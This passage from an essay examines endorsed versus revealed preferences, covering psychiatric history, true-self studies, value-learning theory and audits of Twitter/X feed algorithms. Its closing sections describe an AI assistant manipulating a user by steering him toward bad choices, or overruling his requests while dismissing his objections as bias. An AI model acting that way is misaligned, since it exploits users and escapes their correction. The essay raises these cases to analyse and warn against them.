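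From 1980 to 1987, the American Psychiatric Association's manual included a diagnosis that depended on whether people endorsed their desires. "Ego-dystonic homosexuality" applied to people who had a sustained pattern of homosexual arousal, said they did not want it, and wished for heterosexual relationships. The association had decided in 1973 that homosexuality was not in itself a disorder, and the new diagnosis was a compromise with members who still thought it was. The World Health Organization introduced a similar category in 1990 and removed it from the classification it approved in 2019.

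A man with this diagnosis would have pressed a button to remove his attraction to men, just as the heroin addict would remove his craving. But he might later have changed his mind. Terry Stein, who sat on the association's committee on gay, lesbian and bisexual issues, pointed to a large literature showing that wanting to be straight can be a normal stage in coming to accept a gay identity. The World Health Organization's working group later attributed much of the distress to rejection and discrimination. Critics also argued that, by the same logic, short people who were unhappy about their height had a mental illness.

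Watson's point about upbringing works better here than it does for Huck. Many of these men had absorbed other people's disgust and came to reject it once they could examine it safely. But Watson also imagines a man who thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil and sees no reason to act on them. Watson treats this as a real judgement, so on his account the desire conflicts with the man's values. Anyone who doesn't want to side with the man against his own sexuality has to say that he is wrong about the devil. That is reasonable, but it means that endorsement has full authority only when it does not rest on a mistake.

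### Do observers just pick the side they like?

Many readers will feel that the gay man's attraction is part of who he really is and that the addict's craving is not. The psychologists George Newman and Paul Bloom and the philosopher Joshua Knobe studied this kind of intuition in *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014). In the first of three studies, people were more likely to say that a behaviour reflected a person's true self if they thought the behaviour was morally good. The second study found the same effect and showed that the answers depended on people's own moral values, so those who disagreed about morality also disagreed about which behaviours reflected the true self.

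In the third study, the most relevant to endorsement, the researchers varied whether a belief or a feeling caused the person's behaviour. The preference for good behaviour appeared in both cases. People should have favoured beliefs if they thought of the true self as the reflective part of the mind, or feelings if they thought of it as something deeper and less controlled. Julian De Freitas and colleagues later found the same belief in a good true self among Americans with a low opinion of humanity and in samples from Colombia, Russia and Singapore.

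These studies are about observers' judgments, so they cannot show whether the addict is right to disown his craving. But they do weaken such cases as evidence. Frankfurt's unwilling addict is persuasive partly because nearly everyone agrees that he would be better off without heroin. A gangster who despises his own pity and struggles to suppress it has the same kind of inner conflict, but the studies suggest that most people would say the pity reflects his true self.

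Alexander may have been doing something similar. In 2009 he complained that his unconscious valued the life of a photogenic American above that of a starving Ethiopian, and said he would not respect this morality in another person either. He rejected the view because he thought it was wrong. That is a good reason, but it would be just as good if the view had been conscious.

Cases with less moral content, such as Alexander's disc golf and his friend's coffee, are more useful here because few observers care which hobby or drink a person chooses. If endorsement still seems to matter in these cases, moral approval is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

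### Looking for values underneath

Some recent writers on LessWrong think that endorsement often hides what people value. Ben Hoffman, who posts as Benquo, argues in *Preference Inversion* (2025) that threats can make people adopt the opposite of a preference they already had, until they can no longer report the original one honestly. He describes people, more often women, from conservative Christian communities who learned as children that sex was dirty and still felt that way after they married. He accepts some restrictions, such as Amish and some Orthodox Jewish norms against sex outside marriage, which he thinks promote intimacy within it.

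A reader answered with the example of sweets. Children experience it as coercion when adults stop them from eating as many as they want. But when the reader let himself eat as many as he liked, he found them disgusting except in small amounts. The social rule had been closer to his considered preference than his appetite was. Hoffman replied that moralising about sweets creates the obsession, and reported that his toddler, who had heard little of it, often left them unfinished. One child is not much evidence, especially since Hoffman sometimes withheld sweets too. Later in the discussion, he made a better suggestion: to ask whether a pressure helps people achieve their other goals or leaves them in lasting conflict. That test would distinguish the sweets from the sexual shame, but using it requires assuming that some of a person's other goals are genuine.

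John Wentworth wants to bypass endorsement almost completely. In *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025), he proposes that people find their values by imagining things and noticing which ones feel "yummy", meaning they produce a kind of yearning. His own list includes a great night of dancing and a mathematical theory of how minds work inside. He defines goodness as whatever people tell one another they should value. When the two conflict, he thinks people mostly struggle against themselves, as gay men have done where society condemned their attraction. He does not recommend acting on every impulse, since someone who ignores goodness may end up broke or friendless and so get less of what he values.

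One reader objected that he values helping sick friends even though shopping for them feels annoying and not yummy. Imagining the friend's relief might feel better than imagining the shopping, but the reader's commitment does not seem to depend on this. Another reader asked about a sadist who enjoys torturing animals and has only been taught that it is wrong. Wentworth answered that the sadist might refrain in order to keep his friends, and that if almost everyone enjoyed torturing animals, then by their own values they should do it. His answer is consistent, but many people will take it as a reason to reject the theory.

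Heroin is also a problem for Wentworth's account. He says the drug can overwrite a person's values, so people have good reason to avoid it beforehand but no particular reason to undo the change afterwards. Frankfurt's unwilling addict is a counterexample, because he already has the craving and is desperate to be rid of it.

Alexander has also become more sympathetic to the idea that people can be mistaken about their own preferences. In *In Partial Grudging Defense Of Some Aspects Of Therapy Culture* (2024), he describes a friend who did not realise until their teens that they had preferences about food. When asked for a favourite food, the friend would name something popular or healthy and believe the answer. The friend was very thin and often skipped meals, but began to eat a healthier amount after noticing that some foods were nicer than others. Alexander suggests that some people choose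 a spouse in the same way, and that therapy which helps them "find their true self" may only be giving them the access to their own preferences that most people already have.

This fits his 2011 theory that people identify with whatever makes a good impression, but now he sympathizes with the preference the person had overlooked. The friend's case is easier than the addict's because once the friend noticed what they liked, they had no objection to liking it. Alexander warns that therapists, as authority figures, can easily persuade people that they have preferences they lack. A client who believed them might endorse the new preference as sincerely as the friend endorsed theirs, and might leave a good marriage because of it.

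## What should an AI system do when people's choices and endorsed values differ?

Alexander expected advanced technology to favour the desires that people endorse. He ended his 2011 post on wanting, liking and approving by imagining people who could reprogram themselves at the push of a button, and machines of almost unlimited power that acted on typed commands. Typing takes so little effort that approval alone would be enough to determine what people typed, so they would finally act on their ego-syntonic desires.

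This seems too optimistic, because reducing effort also makes urges easier to act on. The woman who froze her credit cards in a block of ice was relying on the trouble of thawing them to keep her from spending. A dieter might ask an AI system to order vegetables at breakfast and cookies at ten in the evening. Placing both orders would not favor his endorsed values over his urges, and a system that placed only the first would need a reason to give the morning request more weight.

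### Whose values should the machine take?

Some LessWrong writers hoped to avoid this problem by having an AI work out a person's underlying preferences instead of following orders one at a time. In *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences*, Wei Dai (2009) described a simple imaginary mind with two parts, on which such proposals could be tested. The "master" stands for the unconscious and wants health, sex, status and power. The "slave" stands for the conscious mind and controls everything the person says and does. It wants pleasure, the absence of pain, and whatever else the master has made it want.

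The master cannot act directly, but it can give the slave pleasure and pain and rewrite the slave's values. For example, it might make the slave obsessed with number theory because mathematicians have status. If circumstances change, the slave may suddenly decide that mathematics is a waste of time and that it should go into politics and philanthropy. The slave will sincerely believe this because it does not know the master exists.

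Dai saw three ways to extract preferences from this mind. An AI could treat the master and slave as a single agent, in which case the master's goals are the real ones and the love of mathematics is a means to them. It could count only the slave's values, as Alexander's defence of the conscious mind suggests. Or it could look for a compromise, which Dai took to be Robin Hanson's view, though he did not understand the reasons for it.

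Dai worried that under the second option, the AI's goals would depend on when it read the slave's values. If it read them in one year, it would devote itself to number theory, and if it read them a few years later, to philanthropy. He thought this randomness "seems wrong". A commenter replied that people often want things for their own sake even when chance determined what they would want, and gave romantic love as an example. Someone who met his wife because he missed a train does not love her any less for it. This is a good answer for one person's marriage, but it is less reassuring if a powerful machine will read the values once and then act on them permanently.

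The model leaves out akrasia, as Dai acknowledged, and it probably makes the unconscious too skilled. One reader noted that a master who could switch pain off when it served no purpose would do so under torture. But the problem of timing arises for anyone whose endorsed values change for any reason, so it doesn't depend on a scheming master.

### What people would want if they knew more

One response is preference idealization, which replaces a person's present preferences with those they would have under better conditions. The philosopher David Lewis proposed a version in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). He held that to value something is to desire to desire it, so an addict who desires his drugged daze but hates himself for desiring it does not value it. Lewis then defined a value as something people would be disposed to value if they imagined it as fully and vividly as possible.

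Frankfurt's doctor is a problem for the first half of this account, because he wants to desire the drug his patients take, but it would be odd to say that he values it. Lewis's definition works better if the second-order desire is a wish for the first desire to guide one's actions.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later founded LessWrong, wanted a goal that a superintelligent AI could safely pursue. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he suggested that the AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and "were more the people we wished we were". It would act only where these improved wishes agreed. In his simplest example, a diamond is in one of two boxes. Someone who wants the diamond and wrongly thinks it is in box A will ask for box A, but in a clear sense he wants box B.

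Endorsed values can contain the same kind of mistake. Suppose a man gives up sugar because a laboratory mixed up his blood sample with a diabetic's. He approves of his diet, disowns his craving for cookies, and would press a button to remove the craving. By every test Alexander proposed, a helpful assistant should keep cookies out of the house. But if the man knew about the mix-up, he would stop endorsing the diet, eat a cookie, and enjoy it.

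Here the assistant can simply tell him about the blood sample. Then his actual preferences change, and nobody has to act on hypothetical ones. Idealization is more troubling when no single fact would change the person's mind. A man who keeps a religious fast might lose his faith after ten years of reading, or he might become more devout, and the outcome could depend on which books he read first and which friends he argued with. An AI would not be helping him if it cooked him lunch during his fast because one possible future version of him is an atheist.

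Some evidence suggests that the conclusions people reach through ordinary reflection depend on how the reflection proceeds. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite research in which people's assessments of their own values changed with the order of the questions. In another experiment they cite, psychologists gave people a puzzle about choosing between gambles, then argued that one answer was the rational one. Some participants changed their minds and contradicted their earlier judgement. These shifts were small and the studies were short, so longer reflection might remove the shifts or magnify them.

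The choice of ideal conditions matters too. Lewis's conditions are about imagination, while Yudkowsky's are mostly about knowledge and intelligence. A dieter who starts by vividly imagining a warm cookie may not reach the same conclusion as one who starts with the statistics on heart disease. Yudkowsky wanted the process to follow people's own wishes about how to reflect, which is probably the fairest rule available. But those wishes come from people as they are now, so the starting point still influences the result.

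For some people, there may be little left to extrapolate. A commenter on Dai's post mentioned the author of the Time Cube website, who believed that four days occur at once during each rotation of the Earth and built his identity around this theory. The commenter doubted that much of the man would remain after an AI removed his false beliefs.

### The dieter who eats a cookie on nine evenings out of ten

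Even an AI that only had to find out what someone values now would have to infer it from evidence such as the person's choices, ratings and statements. Researchers call this value learning. The most common approach starts with choices.

Suppose a dieter eats a cookie on nine evenings out of ten and always regrets it the next morning. Many value-learning methods assume that people are "noisily rational", meaning that they usually choose what they value more but sometimes slip. In the standard formula, the odds of choosing one option over another are *e* raised to the difference in their value. Odds of nine to one correspond to a difference of about 2.2, so a system using this formula would estimate that the dieter values eating the cookie about 2.2 units more than going without.

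Now suppose that his values favor going without by 1 unit, but seeing a cookie in the evening adds 3.2 units of temptation, which affects his choice but not his values. The difference is again 2.2 units, so he still eats the cookie nine times out of ten. He would do the same if he valued his health enough to favor going without by 100 units and felt 102.2 units of temptation. Watching him for another thousand evenings would give a more precise estimate of the difference, but it wouldn't show how strong his values or the temptation are.

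There are stranger possibilities as well:

| What he values | How he chooses | What would help him |
|---|---|---|
| The cookie, by 2.2 units | Noisily picks the better option | Keeping the jar full |
| Going without, by 1 unit | The same, but temptation adds 3.2 units to the cookie | Keeping cookies out of the house |
| Going without, by 2.2 units | Noisily picks the *worse* option | Keeping cookies out of the house |
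| Nothing | Follows a fixed habit | Nothing, since he has no preferences |

A commenter on Dai's post had already suggested that two agents with different preferences might do exactly the same thing in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann proved a general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function, which is what the person values, and a "planner", which turns those values into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour.

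The result holds even if the AI knows exactly what the person would do in every possible situation, including what the dieter would do if offered Alexander's buttons. Pressing a button that removes the craving reveals the dieter's values only if we assume he is thinking clearly when he presses it. Whatever the AI does without knowing the person's reward function, the person might have one for which the AI's loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

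Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when they have too many, does not help here, even though the last three rows of the table look contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. Any explanation has to reproduce the man's behaviour, and three absurd ones need almost no code beyond that. He might value doing exactly what he does and always choose it, value the opposite and always choose wrongly, or value nothing and simply run a program, like Alexander's blue-minimizing robot.

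The first of these is pure revealed preference, so a machine that favored simple explanations might well agree with Bryan Caplan about the drunk. But it would have equally good reason to think that the drunk hates whiskey and is perfectly irrational, because in any reasonable programming language, flipping the sign of both the values and the planner adds very little to the program. The machine therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their opposite.

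The sensible explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones. It has to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what people will pay and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is longer, but they offer this as a conjecture because nobody has formally defined a sensible explanation.

People judge one another's values and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which nobody can learn from behaviour alone, and that an AI would need some of these too. One such assumption might be that people give too much weight to immediate rewards. Owain Evans and colleagues built systems that assume biases of this kind and infer a person's preferences and biases together. If the dieter chooses fruit at breakfast for that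 evening but chooses a cookie when night comes, such a system would attribute the difference to bias and infer that he values his health.

That conclusion is plausible, but it depends on the assumption. Somebody else could say that the man's judgment is biased at breakfast, because he has just eaten and forgets how much he enjoys a cookie. His regret doesn't settle the matter either. To a system that learns only from behaviour, his saying "I wish I hadn't" is just more behaviour to explain, and a Cynic would explain it as a bid for sympathy. It becomes evidence about his values only if one assumes that people's sincere complaints about themselves are usually right.

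I would look for more kinds of evidence before relying on any one assumption. The dieter might pay a friend to hide the cookies, choose the same way whether he is hungry or full, or still complain when there is nobody to impress. None of these is proof, but anyone who claims he secretly loves his habit would have to explain each one separately.

An AI can also change which situations the dieter faces. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a system manipulates someone when it steers them towards situations in which they choose badly by their own values. An assistant that bakes cookies every evening serves the dieter well if he values cookies, but exploits him if he values his health.

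### What Twitter users clicked on and what they said they wanted

Social media companies face this problem on a large scale. In 2023 Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes, so in effect it relied on users' revealed preferences. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2025) compared the results of this ranking with what users said they wanted.

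In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension. For each user, the extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then read both sets in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

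Overall, users liked the algorithm's choices very slightly better than the most recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its choices of political tweets less, by 0.18. The tweets it chose also expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about that side (0.17). Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm. So engagement reflected what people wanted tolerably well overall but poorly in politics, where anger holds people's attention.

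Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by the user's answers and kept the top ten. This made the selection less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other side and tweets attacking the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such attacks, hostility fell sharply and users did not see more tweets from their own side. The pool was small, though, and half of it came from the engagement algorithm, so it may have held few civil tweets from opponents.

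A quick "yes", "no" or "indifferent" about a tweet also differs from a considered value. Someone might say in a survey that he never wants to see his opponents' tweets, yet think on reflection that he ought to hear from them.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring such values. They asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and achievement, and used a language model to label the values in the users' feeds. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values the algorithm promoted correlated at −0.15 with the users' own. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

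Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, while replies hardly matched them at all and, for Democrats, went slightly against them. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but X may weight a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suspect that people reply to posts that annoy them and are then shown more posts like them. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and only 149 participants supplied the engagement data.

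This fits Alexander's idea that approval governs actions that take little effort, since pressing "like" is easier than composing a retort. It also means that a platform could use both behaviour and surveys, giving more weight to the behaviour that agrees with what people say they value. In an earlier version of the Twitter audit, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) describe one method that does this and another based on whether users come back later. Coming back is weaker evidence of what people value, because people also come back to things they are addicted to, such as heroin.

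### Which kinds of reliance do AI developers accept?

The issue is more personal with chatbots, because people can come to depend on them. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) say that acceptable forms of reliance are those a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude should just supply it. The situation is different if the person has said they want to improve their own skills.

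The rule refers to hypothetical reflection, but the evidence in this example is something the person actually said. Askell and colleagues also warn Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and tell it to ask when a request is truly ambiguous. They therefore call for only a little idealization. They also admit that training may not always produce the behaviour they describe.

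OpenAI's published rules put more emphasis on autonomy and harm. The February 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, a guide to how its models should behave, aimed to give users as much autonomy as was safe and feasible. That October, as Search Engine Journal reported, OpenAI said it was training ChatGPT to notice when someone treated it as a main source of emotional support, and to encourage contact with other people and professional help. OpenAI defined emotional reliance as an unhealthy attachment that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life.

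A test of harm and a test of endorsement can give different results. A widower who talks to a chatbot every night may have decided, after careful thought, that he prefers it to a support group. His reliance could pass the test of endorsement and still count as replacing real-world support. Conversely, a sociable, healthy student might let a chatbot write his essays but wish he wrote them himself. His attachment isn't unhealthy, but he doesn't endorse it.

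### Serving urges or overruling people

An AI system that always obeys the latest request will serve any urge strong enough to prompt one. Companies that sell advertising have a financial reason to accept this, since urges keep people on their sites. The conflict between profit and users' endorsed values may be milder than it looks, since Milli and colleagues report that some platforms kept more of their users after factoring survey answers into their rankings.

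A system that overrules requests in the name of a person's deeper values can make a worse mistake than one that follows them. If a system wrongly gives the dieter a cookie, he can complain in the morning and change his instructions. But if it wrongly concludes that he values health and asks for cookies only out of bias, it may treat his complaints as more bias, and then nothing he says can correct it. The theorem about planners makes this danger more serious, because some set of supposed biases can always explain his objections away.

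It is probably best to let a dieter make the rule himself. At breakfast he could tell his assistant not to order cookies after dinner, and he could cancel the rule at any time, with the change taking effect a day later. The assistant would not have to guess what he would want after ideal reflection. The delay would protect him from a passing urge, and if it turned out that he was happy eating cookies and had felt guilty for no good reason, he would miss one evening's cookie.

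This arrangement assumes his judgement is better at breakfast, and it would fail for someone whose settled instructions come from illness or social pressure. A patient with anorexia might ask the assistant every morning for a year to stop her from ordering dinner. The assistant should refuse for the same reason a doctor would intervene.
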